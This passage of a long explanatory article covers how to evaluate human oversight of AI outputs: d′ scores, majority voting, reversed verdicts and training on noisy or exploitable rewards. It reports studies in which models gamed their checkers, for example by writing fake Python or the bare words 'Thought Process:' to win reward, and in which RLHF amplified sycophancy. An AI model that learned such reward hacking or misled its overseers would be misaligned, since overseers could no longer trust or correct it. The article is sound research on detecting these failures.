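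When people saw explanations for both sides, they rejected more of ChatGPT's errors but also more of its correct verdicts. They seem to have become less deferential but no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, since *d′* was almost the same as with one explanation (0.76 versus 0.74). The passages may have helped people tell them apart, raising *d′* from 0.74 to 0.91, but with 16 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

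Deference does not always lower accuracy, either. With a *d′* of 0.60 and a model that is right 75% of the time, people would give the most correct verdicts by approving about 98% of right guesses and 94% of wrong ones. They would score 75.3%, barely above the 75% they would get by always agreeing with the model, but above the 71% that participants who chatted with GPT-3.5 achieved. By this measure, those participants deferred too little. An overseer whose job is to catch errors would still be right to approve fewer guesses if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

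None of these results resembles the one after RLHF with the task-specific reward, where evaluators approved wrong answers more often than correct ones. The advisers also differed in that nobody had trained them to win judges' approval on these tasks, although researchers told some of them to persuade and selected the most persuasive arguments of others. A consultancy experiment that used an adviser trained this way, and assigned it the right and wrong sides equally often, would test more directly whether such training can make wrong arguments more convincing to people than right ones.

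## What happens when below-chance verdicts are pooled, reversed or used for training?

Organisations rarely act on a single verdict. They may have several people rate each output and follow the majority, or train a model on thousands of verdicts. Combining verdicts cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that most people share.

### Majority voting

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet considered voters who judge independently and are each right with the same probability. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% if that probability is above 50%, and zero if it is below. When three raters are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At 41.5%, the lowest accuracy that Wen and colleagues found, the majority of three is right about 37% of the time. With eleven raters the figure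 is about 28%, and with 101 about 4%.

A clear majority is not enough to show that an output is correct, because the votes alone don't show whether the raters are above or below 50% accuracy. Goodin and Estlund point out in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that, under Condorcet's assumptions, a 60–40 split means that voters are right either 60% or 40% of the time.

Independence is also a strong assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), even people who vote in secret tend to make the same mistakes, because they share evidence and ways of thinking. For example, if an output contains an invented quotation, every overseer who rates it sees that quotation. A more realistic assumption is that raters judge any one output independently but their accuracy varies between outputs. Ties aside, a very large panel will then be right on exactly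 those outputs that more than half of raters judge correctly.

Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on 60 ordinary outputs and 30% of the time on 40 outputs that fool most people. Each rater's overall accuracy is then 54%.

| Raters voting | 60 ordinary outputs | 40 outputs that fool most people | All 100 outputs | If accuracy were 54% on every output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 54% | 54% |
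| 3 | 78% | 22% | 56% | 56% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 58% | 61% |
| 101 | over 99% | under 1% | 60% | 79% |

Voting slightly improves the overall score but makes nearly every verdict on the 40 outputs wrong. If those outputs contain the most harmful errors, a larger panel is a worse safeguard despite its better score. Giving more weight to confident raters may not help, since Koriat found that people are especially confident in wrong answers that most others share.

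An average below 50% is just as hard to interpret. If raters are right 41.5% of the time on every output, a huge panel will be wrong about all of them. If they are right slightly more than half the time on 82% of outputs and almost never on the rest, the average is about the same, but the panel will be right on 82%.

### Reversing the verdicts

Reversing every verdict turns an accuracy of 41.5% into 58.5%. Reversal works if the outputs come from the same source as those in the test and people keep misjudging them in the same way. An organisation could measure accuracy on half of a fixed collection of outputs and reverse the verdicts on the other half.

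Reversing raters' verdicts can backfire when only some outputs mislead people. With the same two kinds of output, suppose that 70 of the 100 outputs in a test fool most people. Raters score 42% on the test, and reversing their verdicts raises that to 58%. But if only 5% of the outputs they see at work fool most people, they are right 68% of the time there, and reversing their verdicts would lower that to 32%.

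Reversing only the verdicts on misleading outputs would be better, but someone has to know which outputs those are. That takes an answer key, or at least a recognisable feature and enough known answers to show that people misjudge outputs with that feature. By the earlier calculation, showing that an accuracy of 41.5% is below chance takes about 270 independent verdicts. The right answers have to come from a more reliable method, and if that method took little time or money, the organisation could use it instead of the overseers.

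Training a model on reversed verdicts rewards it for whatever people reject. At first, the rejected outputs may be correct more often than the approved ones. But the easiest way to be rejected is to make an obvious mistake, such as writing a program that crashes. Once the model learns this, the reversed verdicts reward errors that the overseers correctly rejected.

### Training with random errors

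Training on verdicts resembles a very large vote, in which random errors largely cancel out. Suppose correct outputs should get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, but errors flip 30% of the rewards at random. Correct outputs still average 0.7 and incorrect ones 0.3, so the model can learn the right rule. If errors flip 58.5% of the rewards, correct outputs average 0.415 and incorrect ones 0.585, and the model learns the opposite rule.

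In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how wrong test results affect training. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small language model, on short Python problems, randomly choosing groups of answers to the same problem and flipping every test result in those groups. Without errors, the model's average score on new problems was 0.890. The score stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% errors, was two points lower with 30%, and fell substantially with 40%. The estimates are imprecise, and the loss at 20% could have been as large as 2.9 points.

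If overseers wrongly approve and wrongly reject at different rates, the boundary is not a raw accuracy of 50%. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a common training method in which a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, their simplest model predicts that it changes at the rate:

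d*w*/d*t* = −*η* × (*J*/*σ*) × *w*²(1 − *w*)²

*η* sets the speed of training and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. *J* is the true approval rate minus the false approval rate, and it alone determines the direction of training. Wrong answers become rarer when *J* is positive and come to dominate when it is negative, so the direction changes at a balanced accuracy of 50%. The rater in Case A had a raw accuracy of only 44.5% when most outputs were wrong, but her *J* is +0.15, so training with random errors at her rates would still make wrong answers rarer. A rater can also score above 50% when most outputs are correct and still have a negative *J*.

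Rad and colleagues found the predicted boundary when they trained a model on Python problems with simulated errors. Their theory also predicts that errors only delay learning when *J* is positive, with a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubling the training needed. But real training runs end before the model catches up. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers* that accuracy in Rad and colleagues' experiments reached only 14.6% to 16.0% with a *J* of 0.3, compared with 20.8% without errors. They also describe a different model whose performance collapsed with 30% random errors, which the theory does not predict.

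### Errors that a model can learn to cause

People's mistakes are rarely random. Suppose 50 of 100 outputs are correct, 40 are plainly wrong, and 10 are wrong but contain invented statistics. Overseers approve the correct outputs and the ones with invented statistics, and reject the 40 plainly wrong ones. They are right 90% of the time and their *J* is +0.8. But if the model is rewarded for their approval, a wrong answer with an invented statistic gets as much reward as a correct answer, and inventing one is the only way to get any reward on a question the model cannot answer. If the model learns to put invented statistics in all of its wrong answers, the overseers will approve every output, and *J* will fall to zero.

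Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this kind of error on arithmetic problems in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). Their automatic checker approved every correct answer and any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, and its accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and almost all of its answers were wrong by the end of training.

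The difference depended on how common the word was at first and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Rewarding a common feature of bad answers led to collapse, while a rare feature of bad answers tended to disappear during training. The overall error rate did not predict the results well. In another version, the checker accepted answers close to the right number. Accepting only close answers on one side of that number produced fewer errors at the start but led to worse results.

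When accuracy had merely stopped improving, using a perfect checker to assign rewards in one step out of ten fixed most of the problem. In the "python" case, training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required a perfect checker in every second step.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from 58 studies that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often it occurs. In one of the studies, an AI judge tended to approve answers that opened as if they were about to reason through the problem. By the end of training, 94% of the outputs from the model being trained were just the words "Thought Process:".

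Not every repeated error has this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a small coding model on 250 Python tasks, rewarding some for passing the original tests (about three per task) and others for passing a larger set (about 105 per task). The same wrong programs passed the original tests every time. When a program earned a reward by passing the original tests but would have failed the larger set, it was actually wrong nearly half the time. Yet after 400 training steps, the two groups differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks, and the share of wrongly approved programs had not grown.

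Untrained models already produced the same wrong programs, and Zhang found no sign that the model had learned a general trick for passing weak tests. This fits Egashira and colleagues' findings, since a model can reuse little from a mistake that works on only one task. Larger models or longer training could give a different result. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, training on two easy tests did produce wrong programs that also passed the evaluators' own tests.

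These experiments used automatic checkers. A model in training receives only the rewards, so the same mechanisms should apply when people supply the rewards. But unlike a fixed checker, people may notice a trick after seeing it often enough.

### When RLHF makes a model more sycophantic

RLHF usually relies on comparisons between outputs rather than separate approvals. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Let *A* be 1 if a response agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it, let *r* be the response's reward, and let *β* be how strongly training favours high rewards. With ideal training, the share of agreeing responses changes by:

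Cov(*A*, *e*ᵝʳ) / E[*e*ᵝʳ]

The covariance and the average are over the responses the model gave before this training. Agreement increases if agreeing responses are over-represented among those with very high rewards. When training pressure is weak, it increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections.

Strong training pressure can make a model agree more often even when corrections have the higher average reward. Suppose a model agrees half the time and every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine out of ten agreeing responses earn 0, but the tenth is so charming that it earns 3. Agreement falls to 45% with *β* at 0.5 but rises to 85% with *β* at 2, because stronger pressure concentrates training on the rare charming responses.

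According to Shapira and colleagues, if the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections when the average log-odds of a rater preferring them is positive. The result therefore depends on how strong each preference is, as well as on how many comparisons the agreeing responses win.

A below-chance score on paired outputs does not by itself determine which way training will push the model. For example, suppose raters compare an agreeing response with each of ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. They choose the correction in 46% of comparisons, so they score below chance. But the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing response is −0.09, so weak training would still make the model agree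 less often.

Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they compared the average reward for 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. When the researchers had a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. As with voting, a signal that is right on most questions can make answers worse on the rest.

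Researchers have proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief, and have calculated the smallest penalty that would stop agreement from increasing. They have not tested the penalty in training. Using it would require a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false, so it would still need an answer key.

### Keeping people's judgments independent of the AI

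If an AI system's answer misleads people, an obvious remedy is to have them judge before they see it. Berger and colleagues compared direct advice with an arrangement in which one person judges without seeing the AI's answer. If that person disagrees with the AI, a second person, who hasn't seen its answer either, decides.

This amounts to a majority vote among two people and the AI system. If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*. If each person were right 70% of the time and the AI 77%, the final answer would be right about 81% of the time.

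In all ten datasets, the arrangement was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases. When the advice came with explanations, the arrangement was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all involving the fake hotel reviews that unaided people could barely detect.

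The results are less encouraging for overseers whose main task is to catch the AI's mistakes. Compared with giving advice, the arrangement raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the AI was right but lowered it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. It raised accuracy overall because the AI was usually right. People working alone often made the same mistakes as the AI, so the second person often failed to overrule it.

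Hiding a misleading explanation may therefore not be enough. In the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, people were right on 49% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong when they worked alone, and on only 35% after reading its explanation. In Berger and colleagues' arrangement, two people would both have to be right to overrule ChatGPT. If each was right 49% of the time, the claims were equally hard and the two judged independently, they would overrule it on only 24% of these claims. To do better than 35%, each person would have to be right on more than 59% of them. Both people would also have to answer the question themselves, which overseers often can't do when checking a long program or research in an unfamiliar field.

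## How should an oversight evaluation be designed so that its score can be interpreted?

Si and colleagues could measure how much ChatGPT's wrong explanations misled people because another group had judged the same claims without seeing the explanations. If everyone in an evaluation sees the AI's output, there is no such baseline, and a low score could just as easily be due to the questions as to the output.

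### Comparisons that isolate the effect of the output

| Comparison | What raters see | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No output | The question and its possible answers | The question itself leads people to the wrong answer |
| Another model | The same questions with outputs from an earlier or differently trained model | People do this badly with any AI output on these questions |
| Matched outputs | A correct output to a question for some raters and an incorrect one for others | The model makes its mistakes on questions that are harder to judge |
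| Independent evidence | The output, plus source passages or test results that the model did not select | Nobody could have caught the errors, or the answer key is wrong |

Raters who have not seen an output cannot approve it, but on a two-choice question the experimenter can count their answer as approval if it matches the answer that the hidden output defends. If they pick the right answer 45% of the time, they "approve" 45% of correct outputs and 55% of incorrect ones, which gives a *d′* of −0.25 before they have seen any AI output. Raters cannot judge a program they have not seen, but they can read the problem and guess whether the model solved it.

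These raters should not know what the model answered. Recchia and colleagues warn that overseers who can guess a model's answer may already be inclined to believe it.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues compared the same participants' confidence before and after they saw GPT-4's answer. This requires fewer people than using a separate comparison group, but someone who has already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. A separate group avoids this problem, but it must be large enough to give a precise average. The group without GPT-4's answers had only ten people. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group's average of 73% therefore has a standard error of almost four points.

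Matching correct and incorrect answers by question matters because the questions a model gets wrong often differ from those it gets right. Suppose raters approve 80% of answers to technical questions and 50% of answers to plain ones, whether or not the answers are correct. If 30% of the correct answers and 70% of the incorrect ones are to technical questions, raters approve 59% of correct answers and 71% of incorrect ones. Their *d′* is −0.33, although they are no more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right answer to the same question.

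Experimenters can get matched outputs by running a model repeatedly until it has answered each question both correctly and incorrectly. This method excludes questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Experimenters can instead tell the model which answer to defend, as in a consultancy, but this tests arguments that the model might never produce in ordinary use.

A group without AI help also shows whether the outputs change people's threshold, as the AI's recommendations did in Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment.

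### Attributing a change to training

After a model is trained, overseers may approve a larger share of its mistakes even if those mistakes haven't become more convincing. Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes, of which 20 are obvious and 20 are subtle. If overseers approve 20% of the obvious mistakes and 70% of the subtle ones, the overall false approval rate is 45%. If training then corrects all the obvious mistakes and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 70%.

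To avoid this, the experimenter has to compare the models on the same questions, including enough questions that both models got wrong. She should also test both models at the same time, assign raters at random, and not tell them which model produced an output. Otherwise, a change in the raters could look like a change in the model.

Comparing a model before and after training cannot show which part of the training caused a change. To find out, the experimenter should train another copy of the original model for equally long with a different reward, such as one for correct answers. She should also repeat the training, because a single run may produce unusual behavior by chance.

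The result applies only to the versions of the model and questions tested. Peh and colleagues require designers of tests that allow AI use to remeasure how well the AI does alone whenever the model changes. They add that rewording a question can change how well the model answers it, even when the new wording makes no difference to people.

### Base rates, instructions and confidence

The score is easiest to interpret when the set has equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs. With enough raters, the experimenter can also give each group a set with a different proportion of correct outputs, for example 30%, 50% or 70%, and tell the group that proportion. The groups' thresholds should then differ while *d′* stays about the same. If *d′* changes sign, this may be because impressions of correct and incorrect outputs vary by different amounts, as described earlier.

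If raters do not know the base rate, they will probably guess it. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, describes a theory that people without more precise information fall back on general expectations, such as "most people tell the truth". *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* found that people made too little use of such likelihoods, even though they helped people detect lies. Telling every group the true base rate at least gives them all the same information. But raters who know that exactly half of their 40 outputs are wrong may start counting, so it is better to draw each output at random and tell the raters so.

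*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* gave each of 2,040 people just one of 510 statements to judge. They earned £0.50 for a correct verdict, and they knew that half of all the statements were lies and that an accusation of lying could cost the statement's writer a bonus. An oversight evaluation should likewise state the consequences of each kind of mistake, because they affect how readily people reject an output.

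Having each person judge only one item also prevents them from adapting to the test. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, note that judges learn what is typical of a set of statements, which can make a method look better than it would on a single statement. They recommend analysing each person's first verdict separately. People's threshold for giving a particular verdict can also shift during a session. Benk and Miller found that people who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, were more willing to say a theme was present in the test than in practice, while people working unaided were not.

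Confidence ratings are worth collecting, but the payment should reward overseers for reporting their confidence honestly. Under one suitable rule, an overseer earns $4 minus $4 times the squared gap between the stated probability that the output is correct and the outcome, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. An overseer who thinks an output has a 60% chance of being correct can expect $3.04 for saying 60% and $2.40 for saying 100%.

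### Outputs, raters and the answer key

The number of outputs matters as much as the number of raters, for the reasons given earlier. A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, as Peh and colleagues point out, so a single output per question may be unusually convincing or clumsy. Several outputs per question represent the model better.

Raters should have about the same expertise as the real overseers. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the study's word puzzles had a higher *d′*, but found no difference in threshold. They concluded that experts are just as susceptible to a shift in threshold. Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because the participants were members of the public, and failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none.

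The people who write the answer key should not see the AI's outputs or the raters' verdicts, and they should have more time and evidence than the raters. At least two of them should answer each question independently, and the experimenter should drop any question they still disagree on after discussion. If she later has checkers review only the questions that most raters got wrong, they will mostly fix errors in the key that lowered the raters' score and leave those that raised it, which will inflate the score. She should include other questions in the review and not tell the checkers which are which.

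Before collecting verdicts, the experimenter should choose the main outcome measure, the statistical test, the sample size, the grounds for excluding raters, and a fallback in case the planned analysis fails. Recchia and colleagues published their plans in advance, but some of their planned models did not work, so they reported simpler ones too.

Recchia and colleagues also changed the pay and instructions partway through their second study. In the first wave, people with AI-suggested research questions were less accurate than those without (72% versus 74%, *p* = 0.027). In the second wave they were not less accurate, and there was no significant difference overall. Because the researchers had named the overall comparison as their main test, readers can tell that the first-wave result is exploratory.

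### Checkable facts and useful questions

Teaching overseers what wrong outputs look like is an obvious remedy if they do badly, but similar training has had limited success in lie detection. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies and found that training raised accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation (*g* = 0.33). Trained people caught more lies (*g* = 0.42) but were hardly better at recognising truths (*g* = 0.06). Training about what people say had a larger effect than training about body language or voice.

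Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, suspects that training mostly makes people more cynical. In one meta-analysis he cites, training raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55% and lowered accuracy on truths from 58% to 56%. Those rates imply that *d′* rose from about 0.18 to 0.28, while *c* rose from −0.11 to −0.01. So people became more suspicious, but also slightly better at telling lies from truths.

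In an experiment that Levine describes, some people learned four cues that earlier research had linked to lying. They did worse than people who had learned irrelevant cues or none, because three of the four cues were associated with honesty in the recordings they judged. When the researchers taught cues taken from the test recordings, accuracy was 58%, compared with 50% for no training and 56% for placebo training. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues also found that teaching people to read fleeting facial expressions had no advantage over bogus training.

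A test of a training course for overseers needs a control group that takes an equally long course on an unrelated subject. The test should also use new outputs, because a feature that indicates an error in one set of outputs may indicate correctness in another.

Facts that people can check seem to help more. Brennen and Magnussen conclude that the best current advice is to compare a statement with independent information or with the person's earlier statements. Interviewers should let the person talk freely and introduce the evidence late and gradually. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), a summary of a review by Levine, reports accuracy of up to 77% with expert questioning and 85% when interviewers held back evidence to see whether the suspect would contradict it.

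Levine also cites a trial at international airports. Security agents trained to look for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of the mock passengers sent through screening, while agents trained to ask about the content of people's stories caught about two-thirds. Levine does not say how many genuine passengers each group wrongly stopped, so these figures alone are not enough to calculate *d′*.

Questions can also make accuracy worse. In the final experiment in *Diagnostic Utility*, Levine and colleagues raised accuracy from 32% to 73% by changing the interview questions. In two earlier experiments, the less useful questions led federal investigators, but not students, to the wrong answers. An evaluation with students as raters could therefore miss a problem that affects professionals.

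Researchers dispute how far the highest scores generalise. *Accurate expert deception detection* (Levine and Blair, 2018) responds to critics who called such results an artefact by arguing that experts can do very well when what people say is informative and the interviewer can seek honest confessions. Overseers should not count on honest confessions. A language model may admit an error when pressed, but the admission is useful only if the model does this more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

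In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) advises interviewers to investigate first and then ask questions whose answers they can check. An overseer could similarly find the relevant passage before reading the model's argument, and then ask which other passages might change the answer. Asking "Are you sure?" is less promising because a model can give the same assurance whether it is right or wrong.

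Asking about the same thing several times may also help. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* describes a study in which liars could not easily repeat the same story. About 70% of statements could then be classified correctly from inconsistencies, and 87% from evasive answers. But Recchia and colleagues caution that looking for contradictions would fail with a model that is consistently wrong.

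An experimenter can test whether a question helps raters by having them ask it about both correct and incorrect outputs and checking whether their *d′*, which measures how well they tell the two apart, rises. The test needs a comparison group that asks nothing, because questioning can increase trust by itself. In what Levine calls the probing effect, people become more likely to believe someone who has been questioned, but their judgments do not become more accurate.

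### What different patterns mean

The table assumes that the estimates are precise enough to establish the sign of *d′*, except where it is near zero.

| Pattern | Likely explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score under 50%, but *d′* positive | Overseers approve too readily when most outputs are wrong, or reject too readily when most are right | The base rate and *c* |
| *d′* near zero | Overseers cannot tell the outputs apart, the test is too small, or different types of output have opposite effects | The interval around *d′*, and each type of output separately |
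| *d′* negative even without the output | The questions mislead people, or the answer key or the coding is wrong | The key, the coding and a few very easy items |
| *d′* negative only with the output | Wrong outputs have features that win approval | Matched questions and new raters |
| *d′* negative only after training | Training made wrong outputs more convincing, right ones less convincing, or both | The same questions, another reward and a second training run |
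| *d′* negative only on a few items | A few outputs are misleading, or the key is wrong for them | A blind check of the key and new items of the same kind |

Where a row contains "only", the experimenter has to test the difference between the groups. Suppose *d′* is −0.20 with the output and −0.10 without it, each with a margin of error of 0.15. Only the first is reliably below zero, but the difference between them is 0.10 with a margin of about 0.21, so there is no good evidence that the output lowered *d′*.

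### An invented evaluation

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses a language model to answer questions about long contracts, and its overseers have four minutes to approve or reject each answer. The company has just trained the model on the overseers' approvals and wants to know whether they can still catch its mistakes.

The company prepares 200 two-choice questions and obtains a correct and an incorrect output to each from three versions of the model. It randomly assigns 300 raters to five groups of 60. Raters in the first group each answer 40 questions themselves without seeing any outputs. Raters in the other four groups each judge 40 outputs, all to different questions, and each output has an even chance of being correct. Each group gives 2,400 answers or verdicts. The company names *d′* for the approval-trained model without extra evidence as its main result and calculates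 the intervals with a statistical model that includes both raters and items.

| Group | Correct outputs approved | Incorrect outputs approved | *d′* (95% interval) | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 56% | 44% | +0.30 (+0.10 to +0.50) | 0.00 |
| Model before training | 70% | 48% | +0.57 (+0.37 to +0.77) | −0.24 |
| Model trained on approval | 66% | 76% | −0.29 (−0.49 to −0.09) | −0.56 |
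| Model trained on correctness | 72% | 52% | +0.53 (+0.33 to +0.73) | −0.32 |
| Model trained on approval, plus relevant clauses | 80% | 46% | +0.94 (+0.74 to +1.14) | −0.37 |

Raters became more lenient with the approval-trained model, but leniency alone would not make *d′* negative. The questions don't explain the negative score either, since people who saw only the questions did better than chance. Raters who also received the relevant clauses from a separate search tool rejected more than half of the wrong outputs, so people can catch many of these errors.

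Training on approval is the most likely cause of the low *d′*. *d′* was 0.87 lower for the model trained on approval than for the model before training, and 0.83 lower than for the one trained on correctness, with a margin of error of about 0.28 on each difference. But the company has trained only one model on approval, so it should repeat the training before drawing a general conclusion.

It then looks at individual outputs and finds that 50 of the 200 wrong ones quote a real clause that another clause overrides. Raters approved 94% of these and 70% of the other wrong outputs. They approved 66% of the correct outputs in both sets of questions, so *d′* is −1.14 on the 50 questions and −0.11 on the rest, which is not reliably different from zero. Raters who saw the relevant clauses approved only 40% of the 50 wrong outputs.

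A lawyer who has not seen the verdicts rechecks those 50 questions and 50 others, and finds that five of the answers labeled wrong in the first 50 are defensible. Removing those five questions changes the overall *d′* from −0.29 to −0.28. The company noticed the overridden clauses only after seeing the verdicts, so it writes 60 new questions of this kind for new raters.

A simpler evaluation could have missed the problem. If 85% of the model's outputs at work are correct and overseers approve at the same rates, their accuracy would fall from 67% before training to 60% after, which would not look like a reversal.

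The clauses help, but they do not make the overseers a strong safeguard. With a *d′* of 0.94, overseers who rejected 95% of wrong outputs would also reject about 76% of correct ones. Brennen and Magnussen report almost the same trade-off for a widely used method of analysing witness statements, where catching 95% of lies would mean calling 75% of true statements lies.

### What to publish

Other researchers can check the interpretation only if they have more than an accuracy figure. A report should include:

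- every verdict, with anonymous codes for the rater, question and output, its place in the session, the confidence rating and the time taken
- the true and false approval rates in every group, the number of outputs and verdicts behind them, and *d′* and *c* with their intervals
- the base rate in the test, the estimated base rate at work, what raters knew about either, and how they were paid
- how the experimenter chose the questions and outputs, including those she discarded
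- who wrote the answer key, what they could see, and how often they agreed
- the exact model versions and, if the report blames training, the code and samples of the text that the model and any reward model received
- the plan made in advance, every departure from it, and every comparison tried

Samples of the training text would have revealed the missing stories in the RLHF study much sooner. The questions and outputs are harder to publish, because a test loses its value once future raters or models have seen it. Peh and colleagues keep their live questions secret for this reason. A company could publish a random half of its questions and outputs and let an outside researcher inspect the rest.

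### Cost and realism

All these comparisons cost money. At four minutes per verdict, the invented evaluation would take 800 hours, or $24,000 at $30 an hour, plus the cost of the answer key. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 people at least $840 each for their second study, or about $89,000 in total, but those participants spent some 20 minutes researching each question. If every claim in the five-group study by Si and colleagues had taken two and a half minutes, the time people needed with the Wikipedia passages, the study would have required about 67 hours and cost less than $1,000 at its minimum rate of $14 an hour.

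A company with a small budget could start with one group judging matched correct and incorrect outputs, which is enough to estimate *d′*. If *d′* is negative, the company can add the other groups. It should then retest the original condition with new raters, in case the first result was low by chance.

A more serious objection is that overseers may look less hard for errors in real work than in such tests. To check this, a company can slip known errors into the normal workflow, as the airport researchers did with mock passengers, and remove any that overseers approve before the errors do harm. This takes longer, because errors have to stay rare. If 5% of outputs are wrong, overseers must review 2,000 outputs to see 100 errors. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's own, or overseers may spot them too easily.

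Even a realistic test of individual verdicts covers only part of human oversight. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That reduction also depends on whether overseers can intervene in time, and on whether others, such as developers who monitor many outputs over weeks, notice what a single reviewer misses. An organisation that relies on those checks has to test them too, for example by planting the same kind of error repeatedly and recording how long anyone takes to notice the pattern.
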